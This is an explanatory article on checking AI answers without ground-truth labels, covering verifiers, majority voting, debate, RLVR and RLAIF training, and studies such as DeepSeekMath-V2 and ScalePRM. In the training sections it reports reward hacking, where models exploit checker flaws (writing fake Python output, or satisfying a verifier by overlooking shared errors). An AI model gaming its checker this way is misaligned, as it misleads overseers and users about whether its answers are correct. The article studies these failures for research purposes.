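# Verifiers and debate as ways to check AI answers without ground-truth labels

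## Checking an answer when nobody has the correct one

Label-free checking means judging whether an AI system's answer is correct without having the correct answer to compare it with. Most research covers three methods: having a second model grade the answer, measuring agreement among the model's own repeated attempts, and having models debate the answer before a judge. Developers use these methods to choose which answer to give a user, to decide which answers to reinforce in training, and to adapt a model to the questions it is currently receiving.

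Verifiers and debate replace the ground-truth label, which is a known correct answer or a mechanical test of correctness used to score an answer. For a competition maths problem, the label is the number in the answer key. For a program, it is usually a set of unit tests, which run the code on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. Labels are imperfect. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that 11% of the problems in HumanEval, a widely used programming benchmark, have wrong reference solutions. It also cites an audit of answer-matching software for mathematics, in which four configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the key. Labels are still useful because their errors are usually unrelated to those of the model being tested.

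### Why the label may be missing

In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 500 questions with no known answer from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They started with about three million unanswered posts and kept those that were at least two years old, had many views and votes, and had received no reply at all. Language models and then human reviewers narrowed down the rest. The final set ranges from open problems in mathematics to requests for the title of a novel whose plot the asker only partly remembers.

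More often an expert could supply the label, but according to *FUSE* (2026), a paper on combining several verifiers, developers settle for imperfect models as graders because expert labels take time and money. Labels also become more expensive as models improve. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that better models need harder training questions, which fewer people can answer, and that reliable labels become increasingly infeasible in any field where a model reaches or passes expert level. At that level, experts may not know the correct answer themselves.

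The correct answer may also be missing because a user has only just asked the question. It may be easy to work out, but the system has to reply before anyone does so. Many such requests may have no single correct answer. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) lists summaries of long documents, open-ended research and trade-offs between values among the tasks that lack ground truth.

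### What the check is for

The generator is the model that writes an answer. A verifier is a model or program that takes a question and an answer and returns a verdict or score on whether the answer is correct. A judge is the person or model that makes the final decision, either on a single answer or after hearing arguments about it. In a debate, models argue against each other before a judge decides. Typically, a generator proposes an answer and a critic looks for flaws in it.

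The oldest use of a verifier is to select among answers. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) describes the standard form of best-of-N, in which the generator writes N independent answers, the verifier scores each one, and the system returns the answer with the highest score. In rejection sampling, the generator writes one answer at a time and the system returns the first that the verifier accepts. Both methods succeed only if the generator produces a correct answer and the verifier picks it out. A generator can produce a correct answer far more often than a selection method finds it. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, examined samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, on the MATH benchmark of competition problems. With enough attempts, the model produced at least one correct answer on 98% of the problems, but its most common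 answer was correct on about 43%.

A check can also accept or reject a single answer without ranking it against others. Nie and colleagues needed this for their unsolved questions. Their automatic checker screens answers before human experts read them, so each wrong answer it accepts wastes an expert's time.

The remaining use is training, where the verdict becomes a reward, a number that makes some answers more likely in future and others less. When the reward comes from a label, the method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an open recipe for training language models, introduced the name; a verification function takes the place of the learned reward model used in training from human preferences. The generator writes a group of answers to one question, and a program gives each a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. A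 common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, then compares each reward $r_i$ with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If two of eight answers are correct, each of those two gets a value of about +1.73 and each of the other six gets about −0.58, and the update shifts probability from the six towards the two. If all eight get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question. Gupta and Joshi credit DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, with popularizing the approach, which most open reasoning models now depend on.

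Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) needs no label and uses a model's verdict as the reward. In the version that Kenton and colleagues trained, a judge model grades each solution eight times independently, and the reward is the share of favourable votes. The judge stays frozen while the generator improves. Because a judge needs only instructions, RLAIF can handle tasks for which nobody could write a checking program, but the generator also learns from the judge's mistakes. Some hybrid methods that He and colleagues study keep the matching program of RLVR but replace the label with the majority answer among the model's own attempts.

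### Error rates, precision and verifier gain

A checker that says only yes or no can accept a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a correct one (a false negative). Its true positive rate is the share of correct answers it accepts, and its false positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts. To judge how far to trust an accepted answer, a user needs a third measure, verifier precision, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) introduces verifier gain, which is precision minus the generator's unaided accuracy.

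Suppose a generator answers 1,000 questions and gets 300 right, and a checker accepts 90% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Wrong answers | 140 | 560 | 700 |
| Total | 410 | 590 | 1,000 |

Of the 410 accepted answers 270 are correct, so precision is 65.9%. Unaided accuracy was 30%, which makes the gain 35.9 points.

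How much of that gain turns up in practice depends on what the system does with a rejection. Iyengar derives the success rate for a system that draws N answers to a question, returns one of the accepted ones at random, and abstains if there are none, with an abstention counting as a failure. Write $a$ for the chance that an answer is both correct and accepted (0.27 here) and $s$ for the chance that it is accepted at all (0.41). Then

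$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

With one draw, the system succeeds 27% of the time, slightly less often than with no checker, because the checker rejects some correct answers. Success rises to 52% with three draws and 65.5% with ten, but it can't exceed the checker's precision, $a/s$, which is 65.9%. The chance that at least one of ten answers is correct is 97%, and only a better checker can close the gap between that and the system's success rate.

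The calculation assumes that every question is equally hard. At the opposite extreme, a generator always solves 300 of 1,000 questions and never solves the other 700. Resampling then adds nothing, because the checker eventually accepts a wrong answer to each of the 700 and accuracy stays at 30%. Real question sets fall between these extremes, and some are close to the second. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves the average MATH problem 27% of the time. If all problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct answer on 96% of them. They actually do so on only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems Iyengar looked at. Verifier gain is therefore best read as an upper limit on what resampling can add.

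Precision also depends on how often the generator is right. If only 50 of the 1,000 answers had been correct, the same checker would have accepted 45 of them along with 190 wrong ones, for a precision of 19%. Nie and colleagues saw this effect when they tested their checkers on 500 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions with known answers. Their most precise checker gave the right verdict 85.4% of the time, yet only 40% of the answers it accepted were correct. The published rates imply that 65 of the 500 answers were correct, so a checker that rejected every answer would have been right 87% of the time. Overall accuracy is therefore of very little use for judging a checker on hard questions, where people most want to check answers without labels.

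### Why false positives cost more in training

When a checker is used only to select answers, a false negative usually means drawing one more answer. In training, it denies a correct answer its reward, though the generator can still earn reward later by writing correct answers in a form the checker accepts. A false positive in training makes a wrong answer more likely. If the checker accepted that answer because of a feature the generator can reproduce, the next batch contains more answers with that feature, and rewarding them makes the feature more common still.

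When a verifier's errors are random, false positives and false negatives differ only modestly in their effect on training. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) show mathematically in *Rate or Fate?* that the direction of learning under random errors depends on the difference between the true positive rate and the false positive rate. The model improves if the true positive rate is higher, drifts if the two are equal, and gets worse if it is lower. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems while flipping verdicts at random. The model began at about 12.8% accuracy and reached 20.8% with clean rewards. With that difference fixed at 0.3, it reached 16.0% when all the errors were false negatives and 14.6% when all were false positives. This 1.4-point gap comes from one small model and is not enough on its own to show that false positives do more harm.

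Checker errors that follow a pattern affect the trained model much more than random errors do. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on arithmetic with deliberately broken checkers. One checker rejected every correct answer written in English. A Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving, but later than it otherwise would have. Another checker accepted anything containing the word "python". Accuracy fell to almost zero because the models began writing Python-like code and making up its output. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward by exploiting the checker's errors instead of by answering better.

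The rule has limits. If a verifier rejects every correct answer in a subject, the model has nothing to learn from in that subject. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found that inverting all the test results for a randomly chosen 20% of answer groups lowered a code-writing model's score by less than one point on average, although their confidence intervals allow for larger losses. Their trials with unequal error rates could not isolate a general trade-off between precision and the share of correct answers accepted. On present evidence, the serious damage comes from false positives that a generator can learn to trigger.

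This matters for label-free checking because, as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) notes, rule-based checkers tend to reject correct answers while language-model judges tend to credit wrong ones. In one comparison on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, Gupta and Joshi report that the rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while the language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. There are exceptions, such as a reward model in the survey that accepted only 2% of wrong answers and rejected 39% of correct ones. But replacing a program with a model's judgment will often shift the errors toward accepting wrong answers, which is more harmful.

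### Testing a label-free check with hidden labels

To test whether a check works, researchers need to know which answers were correct. They therefore take tasks that have labels, hide the labels from the generator and the checker, and use them only at the end to score the procedure. Kenton and colleagues did this with maths problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Their debate and RLAIF runs never used the labels as rewards, and the accuracy of a separate RLVR run that did served as an approximate upper limit.

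Hidden-label experiments can make a method look better than it is if the experimenter uses the labels to choose which result to report. Training on a judge's verdicts often improves a model for a while and then makes it worse. An experimenter can use the hidden labels to find the peak and report it, but a developer with no labels, as Kenton and colleagues point out, cannot tell when to stop. A method that stays accurate over many training steps is therefore more useful in practice than its peak score suggests. Hidden-label experiments also favour questions with short, definite answers, since those are the ones that have labels, and checking a research report or a summary is a different task.

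### The four premises

The argument for relying on label-free checks has four premises.

1. Checking is easier than answering. At the least, the checker has to accept correct answers at a higher rate than wrong ones, or the verifier gain is zero or negative.
2. The checker does not share the answerer's errors. If both hold the same misconception, the checker accepts the very mistakes that the generator is most likely to make, and asking more checkers may not help. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500 won over at least six of eight language-model judges.
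3. The checker still works once a model is trained to satisfy it. Error rates measured beforehand describe the answers the generator was writing then, and training changes those answers. Selecting among the answers of a fixed model does not need this premise.
4. Success measured on labelled tasks carries over to unlabelled ones. Every hidden-label experiment takes this for granted, and none can test it on the questions that matter most, since those have no labels to reveal afterwards.

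## Whether checking is easier than answering

The idea that checking is easier than answering comes from computational complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. A standard example is the Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network of points that visits each point once and returns to the start, using only the lines that join them. You can check a proposed route through ten points by confirming that its ten lines exist, but finding one by trial and error may mean going through 181,440 routes, or about 60 million billion with twenty points. Similarly, a filled Sudoku grid is correct if it keeps the given numbers and no row, column or box repeats one, but filling it can take a long search. Nobody has found a method that solves every large problem of this kind quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

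This argument applies when the question states conditions that an answer must meet. The question "Who wrote this novel?" states none that a checker could test without already knowing something about the novel. The argument also assumes that the checker makes no mistakes in testing the answer, but a language model may make some.

### Measuring the gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned the intuition into something they could measure, the generation-verification gap. Let $J(f)$ be the average accuracy of a generator $f$. A verifier $g$ gives each answer a score $\hat{u}_g$, and a function $w$ turns the score into a weight. In the simplest version, the weight is 1 if the score reaches a threshold and 0 if it doesn't, so low-scoring answers drop out. Write $f[w(\hat{u}_g)]$ for the generator's answers after this reweighting. Then

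$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J\big(f[w(\hat{u}_g)]\big) - J(f)$$

When $f$ and $g$ are the same model, the gap measures how much the model's answers improve when it filters them itself. If 40% of its answers to a question are correct, and 55% of those it keeps are correct, the gap on that question is 15 percentage points.

The generation-verification gap resembles verifier gain, except that the filter works on each question separately before the results are averaged. If a generator always solves some questions and never solves the others, a checker that only tells the two groups apart has a large verifier gain but a gap of zero.

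A generator that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one point. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each question by the room left for it. With $J_x$ for accuracy on question $x$,

$$\text{gap}_{\text{rel}}(f,g) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{J_x\big(f[w(\hat{u}_g)]\big) - J_x(f)}{1 - J_x(f)}\right]$$

The study tested open models of the time from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Each model wrote 128 answers per question and judged each answer once. The smallest models, and the older Llama-2-7B, solved some of the problems but gained nothing from judging their answers under nearly every way of asking for a verdict. Larger models did gain, and when they reasoned before giving a score out of ten, the relative gap rose steadily with pre-training compute. The absolute gap showed no such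 trend and could be small. In one comparison, three ways of asking Qwen-2-72B for a verdict each added 2.1 to 2.5 points.

Repeating the process brought little further improvement. When Song and colleagues repeatedly filtered models' answers and retrained the models on those that passed, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models with 7 and 72 billion parameters. The retrained models also solved fewer problems when allowed many attempts, possibly because the filter had removed rare correct answers.

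Song and colleagues then tried 288 Sudoku puzzles on a 4×4 grid, where theory predicts a large gap, and 3,610 factual questions from the Natural Questions benchmark, where they expected none. The table gives accuracy in per cent and the gap in points for three sizes of Qwen-2.

| Model size | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap | Factual accuracy | Factual gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.62 | 0.04 | 13.87 | 0.04 |
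| 7 billion | 2.09 | −0.07 | 29.09 | 0.79 |
| 72 billion | 8.82 | 16.99 | 41.45 | 0.28 |

On Sudoku, filtering almost tripled the largest model's accuracy but didn't help the others. Checking a 4×4 grid only requires looking for repeats in twelve groups of four numbers, yet the smaller models couldn't do this well enough for filtering to help. Song and colleagues suggest that this is because pre-training data contains plenty of checked mathematics but few checked Sudokus. They offered this explanation after seeing the results and did not test it. Whatever the reason, the amount of computation a check needs in theory doesn't reliably predict whether a particular model can do it.

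### Recalling a fact and recognising it

The lack of a gap between checking and answering on factual questions is easier to explain, because a model that has never learned who won a match has nothing to check a proposed winner against. But Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found in *The Future of Facts* that language models can recognise a name they couldn't have recalled, as people often do.

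Researchers invented 150 facts, such as the name of a cure for a fictitious disease, and trained eight open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on ten paraphrases of each. They asked the models to produce each fact, to confirm it, and to reject a false version. The models consistently learned to verify a fact before they could produce it. For a time, they verified facts well above chance but produced almost none correctly. Further training on unrelated facts damaged their ability to produce the facts much more than their ability to verify them.

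Updating a fact caused a different problem. After training on sentences with a new answer, the models produced the new answer but accepted both it and the old one as correct. The training data didn't include a statement that the old answer was now wrong, and real news reports often don't either. A checker in this state gives false positives on outdated facts.

Davidson and colleagues found a similar pattern in commercial models when they asked about share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. Models could neither produce nor verify the most obscure facts and could do both for the best-covered ones. For facts in between, they were better at verifying than producing. For basketball games from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 produced the right score 50% of the time. When the researchers proposed scores, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the incorrect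 ones. If those rates also held for its own answers, keeping only the answers it accepted would raise accuracy from 50% to 87%.

This appears to contradict the earlier null result. Davidson and colleagues suggest that training covered the facts in Natural Questions so well that models had become as good at answering the questions as at checking answers. That is hard to reconcile with the table, where even the largest model got 59% of the questions wrong. The explanation could still be true if the model knew nearly every fact either thoroughly or not at all, but neither study shows this.

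A more likely explanation is that the two studies tested different kinds of wrong answer. Davidson and colleagues mostly supplied the candidates themselves, while Song and colleagues had each model sort its own answers, and a model already finds its own wrong answers plausible. A bias towards its own answers would make it even less likely to reject them. Plausibility did matter in another of Davidson and colleagues' tests, on weekly music charts, where models were less likely to reject a wrong song if it had held the same chart position in a neighbouring week than if it was picked at random from the top ten. The studies also used different models and prompts, which could explain some of the difference in results. Models can clearly recognise some facts that they can't recall, but nobody has yet shown that this lets them filter their own factual answers.

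### A bare answer and a long proof

Suppose the generator returns only "1,344". If the task was to find a root of an equation, the checker can substitute the number and see whether the equation holds. If the task was to count the ways to seat some guests, the checker probably has to do the count itself.

Models often check an answer by solving the problem themselves, even when they can read the full solution. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's solutions to 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The verifiers tended to work out their own answer and compare it with the one they were judging. When they wrongly rejected a solution to a hard problem, their own solution contained a mistake in 39.1% of cases. A verifier with no reasoning to inspect would presumably depend even more on solving the problem itself.

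Solving the problem again can still be a useful check. Suppose a generator and a checker each get 30% of answers right, independently, and the checker accepts an answer only if it matches its own. Both are right 9% of the time and both are wrong 49% of the time. If two wrong answers match one time in twenty, false matches make up about 2.5% of all cases, and 79% of accepted answers are correct. If wrong answers match half the time, only 27% of accepted answers are correct, which is worse than the 30% without a check. Checking here is exactly as hard as answering, so the benefit comes entirely from using a checker that rarely makes the same errors as the generator.

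A long proof gives the checker plenty to inspect, but the proof is correct only if every step is. A checker that catches a false step 80% of the time and wrongly objects to a sound step 1% of the time would pass 61% of correct 50-step proofs and 12% of 50-step proofs with one false step. At 200 steps, it would pass only 13% of correct proofs. A more lenient checker would pass more correct proofs but also miss more errors. Written proofs also usually leave out steps, and a checker that fills them in is doing some of the prover's work. A formal proof avoids these difficulties because it spells out every step in a language that a program can check.

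Zhou and colleagues' error rates don't apply directly to proofs, because they counted any solution with the right final answer as correct, even if its reasoning was wrong. But they found that some errors are much harder to detect than others.

### Harder problems and stronger generators

Zhou and colleagues measured a problem's difficulty by how often the 15 models solved it. Verifiers accepted correct solutions less often as problems got harder. Their ability to reject wrong solutions showed no consistent trend with difficulty and depended much more on which model had written the solution.

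In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B, so its false positive rate rose from 32% to 83%. If a generator is right 80% of the time and a verifier accepts every correct answer, 93% of accepted answers are correct at the lower false positive rate. At the higher rate, 83% are correct, compared with 80% without checking.

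Weaker models often contradict themselves or get basic arithmetic wrong. When Zhou and colleagues used another model to look for such surface errors in incorrect solutions, it found fewer as the generators improved. A strong generator is more likely to overlook a case early and then reason consistently to a wrong conclusion. Such a solution looks sound unless the verifier notices the missing case.

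A better verifier helps only on some problems. On problems of medium difficulty, models' ability to check answers rose almost linearly with their ability to solve problems. On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy (the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected) levelled off at about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. On hard reasoning problems in ordinary language, verifiers did worse than guessing.

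Filtering therefore helps weaker generators most. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Google's Gemma2-27B led the smaller Gemma2-9B by 10.3 points. After OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the lead shrank to 2.5 points. For strong generators, filtering added at most about ten points, and a 7-billion-parameter verifier did nearly as well as GPT-4o.

The models in this study are no longer the strongest, and newer verifiers would catch more of these errors. But newer generators make errors that are harder to catch. In 2024, Song and colleagues also found that, with the verifier fixed, the gap shrank as the generator grew. As a model that checks itself grows, its answering and checking both improve. The rising relative gap in their maths results suggests that checking kept up with answering across the models they tested, but doesn't establish that it will continue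 to.

### Whether one skill brings the other

The correlation between solving and checking could just mean that more capable models are better at both. It doesn't show whether a model learns one skill by learning the other.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, proved that a model can become a perfect checker while remaining almost unable to answer. They considered a checker that scores an answer by how much more probable the trained model $\pi$ makes it than the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ did:

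$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\beta$ is a positive constant. Since a higher score means a higher probability of writing the answer, it seems that a model could only learn to score correct answers highly by learning to produce them. The theorem shows otherwise. Let $C(x)$ be the set of correct answers to question $x$. The model can score every correct answer above every wrong one by a margin $\delta$ even if

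$$\pi(C(x) \mid x) \le \pi_{\text{ref}}(C(x) \mid x)\, e^{\delta/\beta}$$

One way to build such a model is to multiply the probability of each correct answer by $e^{\delta/\beta}$ and rescale so that all the probabilities sum to one. Each correct answer then scores exactly $\delta$ more than each wrong one. Suppose the original model writes a correct answer once in a billion attempts and $e^{\delta/\beta}$ is 20. The new model ranks answers perfectly but still needs about 50 million attempts to write a correct one.

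The theorem shows only that such a model exists. To test whether training would produce one, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-1B, a small open model, on 1,000 graphs with ten points each. Every example paired an ordering of the points that formed a Hamiltonian cycle with one that didn't. On 200 new graphs, the model ranked the correct ordering higher 99.3% of the time. The model was also asked to write a cycle itself, once for each training and test graph, and never succeeded.

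This result is clear, but the checking task may have been easy. The average graph had about 17 of the 45 possible lines, so a random ordering would use a missing line at about six of its ten steps. If the wrong orderings were random, few were close to valid. The model also only had to pick the better of two orderings, which is easier than deciding whether a single one is valid.

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of training directly. They trained three Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems for 1,000 steps each. In one run, a model earned reward for correct answers, while in another it earned reward only for correctly judging its own answers. The table shows average percentage accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, followed by percentage accuracy in judging solutions written by a different model.

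| Model size | Answering, after answer training | Answering, after verification training | Checking, before training | Checking, after answer training | Checking, after verification training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2 | 21.7 | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| 3 billion | 28.5 | 29.5 | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| 7 billion | 38.9 | 38.4 | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

Training models to answer barely changed how well the smallest one checked answers, and it made the 3-billion-parameter model worse at checking. Training models to verify improved checking at every size, and these models answered about as well as those trained to answer. They also wrote less, with the largest using about a quarter as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to verify teaches a model to answer, but not the reverse.

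The study's results support the second half of that claim better than the first. Training the 7-billion-parameter model to answer problems raised its checking score by 4.4 points, nearly as much as the 5.0 points it gained from training to verify. These scores measure how well the model checks another model's solutions, so they are only indirect evidence about self-verification. The study also covers just one model family, on mathematics, at sizes far below those of current commercial systems.

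Verification training also used labels. A program compared each answer with a reference answer to determine which verdict to reward. The researchers also used those labels to balance correct and incorrect examples, and to discard questions that the model never solved. The experiment shows that using labels to train a model to check answers can also teach it to answer questions, but it did not test whether a model could teach itself to check without labels.

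### Where the premise holds

Checking is most clearly easier than answering when the question states explicit conditions, a wrong answer visibly breaks one of them, and the model is capable enough to test them. Examples include constraint puzzles, timetables, and equations whose solutions can be substituted back in. Developers can often write a program to check answers to these same tasks, so they don't need a model's judgment.

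The premise that checking is easier than answering is less reliable for moderately difficult problems, where it depends on the generator being weaker than the verifier, or at least making errors that are easy to detect. For facts, the premise holds when the model has learned enough to recognise an answer but too little to recall it, and someone else proposes the candidates. It fails for facts the model never learned. Checking also helps little when a strong generator answers hard problems, because verifiers then reject many correct answers and accept most of the wrong ones.

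## How verifiers are trained and combined

A verifier meant for questions without labels is usually trained on questions that have them. Developers grade a large set of answers to solved problems, train a model on the grades, and then use it on other problems, hoping its judgments will be accurate there too. This training still requires labels, and methods differ in how much labelled data they need and what the labels describe.

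### Outcome, process and generative verifiers

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained what is now called an outcome verifier. They created the GSM8K word problems for this purpose and used 7,500 of them for training. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on the worked solutions, then had it generate 100 new solutions to each problem. A solution was labelled correct if its final number matched the known answer. They then trained a second model on these labels to estimate the probability that a given solution to a problem was correct. On new problems, generating 100 solutions and choosing the one the verifier scored highest (best-of-N selection) helped about as much as making the generator 30 times larger.

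Known answers to 7,500 problems were enough to label 750,000 solutions, but a solution that reached the right number by faulty reasoning counted as correct. With few training problems, the verifier didn't help. Cobbe and colleagues think it was memorising answers before it had learned anything general about good reasoning. They also found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than the reverse, and suspected that the verifier often relied on rough cues instead of checking the solution thoroughly. Developers still train verifiers this way. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), for example, describes outcome verifiers trained on the same kind of final-answer labels.

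A process verifier scores each step of a solution, so it can give a low score to faulty reasoning even when the final answer is right. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues trained one on solutions whose individual steps had been labeled by people. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) report in *ScalePRM* that this dataset has 800,000 step labels for only 12,000 problems, or about 67 per problem.

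*Math-Shepherd* (2024) replaced the human annotators with rollouts, in which a model completes the solution several times from a given step. If the completions reach the known answer, the step gets a good label. This method needs only one known answer per problem, but it measures whether a model can still succeed from a step, not whether the step is correct. A model may correct an earlier mistake, or make a new one after a correct step.

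Outcome and process verifiers of this kind output only numbers. *Generative Verifiers* (2024) trained a language model to write its verdict as text, optionally after reasoning about the solution. The training examples still depended on known answers, because the model that wrote the sample critiques could see them. Written reasoning lets a verifier use more computation on a difficult solution, and people or other models can inspect it.

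### DeepSeekMath-V2 and the meta-verifier

These uses of a final answer don't work for proofs, because the question already states the conclusion. The Chinese company DeepSeek therefore started from expert judgments. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) collected 17,503 competition problems that ask for proofs, had an existing model write and revise candidate proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. The mathematicians gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a generally sound proof with small errors or omissions, and 0 to a proof with a fatal error or serious gap.

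The verifier receives the problem, the proof and the scoring rules, but no reference solution. It writes a list of flaws and then a score. In training, if the output followed the required format, the reward was $1-|s'-s|$, where $s'$ is the verifier's score and $s$ is the expert's.

This reward ignores the list of flaws, so a verifier that correctly gives a bad proof 0 gets the full reward even if every flaw it lists is imaginary. Shao and colleagues had experts score the verifier's written analyses too, and trained a meta-verifier on those scores. The meta-verifier reads a problem, a proof and an analysis, and judges whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so that invented flaws lowered the reward. The average quality of the analyses, as scored by the same meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while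 the accuracy of the proof scores stayed the same. Because the meta-verifier also supplied the reward, part of this improvement may come from the verifier learning to write analyses that the meta-verifier overrates.

The verifier then served as the reward for training a proof generator. Shao and colleagues noticed that a generator asked to write a proof and assess it in one go tended to call it correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. They therefore made the generator write a self-assessment after each proof and rewarded both parts:

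$$R = R_{\text{format}}\,(0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z), \qquad R_Z = (1-|s'-s|)\,R_{\text{meta}}$$

Here $R_Y = s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the score the generator gives itself, and $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the quality of the self-assessment. $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the output has the right format and 0 otherwise. If the verifier gives a proof 0 and the generator gives itself a perfect score, the reward is 0. If the generator also gives itself 0 and describes the flaws accurately, the reward is 0.24. A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1, so a good proof still earns far more than an accurate assessment of a bad one. But because $s$ is only the verifier's judgment, the generator earns the most by overlooking any error that the verifier overlooks.

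As the generator improved, its errors became subtler and experts needed longer to find them. Shao and colleagues gradually automated the labelling:

1. The verifier analyses each proof several times, independently.
2. Several meta-verifications examine every analysis that reports a flaw, and the analysis stands if most of them confirm it.
3. If enough of the analyses that give the lowest score stand, the proof gets that score as its label.
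4. If no analysis reports a flaw that stands up, the proof gets the label 1. Proofs that fit neither case go to experts or out of the dataset.

The procedure depends on repeated analyses being more likely to catch a real flaw than a single analysis, and on a flaw being easier to confirm than to find. In the last two rounds of training, the automatic labels replaced the experts entirely. Shao and colleagues report that quality checks showed the labels agreed well with expert judgment, but they give no agreement rate.

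More analyses help only with flaws the verifier can sometimes detect. If each analysis independently has a 10% chance of catching a flaw, all 64 analyses will miss it in about one in 850 proofs. If the verifier cannot recognise the flaw, all 64 will miss it. The proof then gets the label 1, and the next verifier is trained on that label.

For the hardest problems, the finished model kept a pool of candidate proofs, starting with 64, and wrote 64 analyses of each. It then repeatedly took the 64 best proofs from the pool and rewrote them in response to the reported flaws, until a proof passed all 64 of its analyses or 16 rounds were complete. The same model wrote and checked the proofs, and mathematicians graded the highest-scoring ones. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, it solved four of six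 and earned partial credit on another. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates in which the best human score was 90.

These grades are good evidence that the model can write proofs, but weaker evidence about its false positive rate. Its proofs of the fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, and on the others it usually identified the real flaws in its own proofs. But it failed to fully solve only four problems across the three contests, which is too few to show how often a wrong proof would pass. Shao and colleagues also report that the model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 in-house problems. They graded that comparison with their own final verifier, which probably favours a generator that DeepSeek had trained to satisfy its verifiers.

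### ScalePRM and step labels from repeated checking

DeepSeek needed experts to get started, but Rahman and colleagues tried to produce step labels without experts or known answers. Qwen2.5-14B wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 maths problems. The larger Qwen3-32B then checked every solution 16 times, marking each step correct or incorrect, and the majority verdict became the step's label. From the 16 written checks, the researchers picked one that agreed with the majority on every step, and they trained a 14-billion-parameter verifier on about 63,000 such examples.

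They tested the result on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which human experts had marked the first wrong step, if there was one. A verifier has to find that step or report that there is none. Its score, F1, is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones, so it can't score well by accepting or rejecting everything. The table compares four ways of producing the training data, both for a verifier that gives only step verdicts and for one that explains each verdict before giving it.

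| Source of the training data | F1, verdicts only | F1, with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| One check per solution | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| Checker sees the correct answer | 66.4 | 63.2 |
| 16 checks, majority on the final verdict | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| 16 checks, majority on each step | 67.5 | 65.7 |

Taking a majority vote over repeated checks of each step did slightly better than showing the checker the correct answer. Rahman and colleagues' explanation is that a checker who knows the answer accepts bad steps when the solution ends correctly and rejects good steps when it doesn't. That is plausible, but their direct evidence shows only that voting improves the labels. When they annotated 788 steps without seeing the automatic labels, they agreed with the majority vote on 89% of steps and with a single check on 76%. This leaves open whether knowing the answer made the labels worse, and whether showing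 the checker the answer would improve on 16 votes.

The same figures also show how much the 16 checks repeat one another's mistakes, which is an example of the second premise within a single model. If each check were right on 76% of steps and the errors were independent, the majority would be right on nearly 99% of them, but the actual agreement was 89%. The checker evidently gets some steps wrong repeatedly, and more votes from the same model won't correct those labels.

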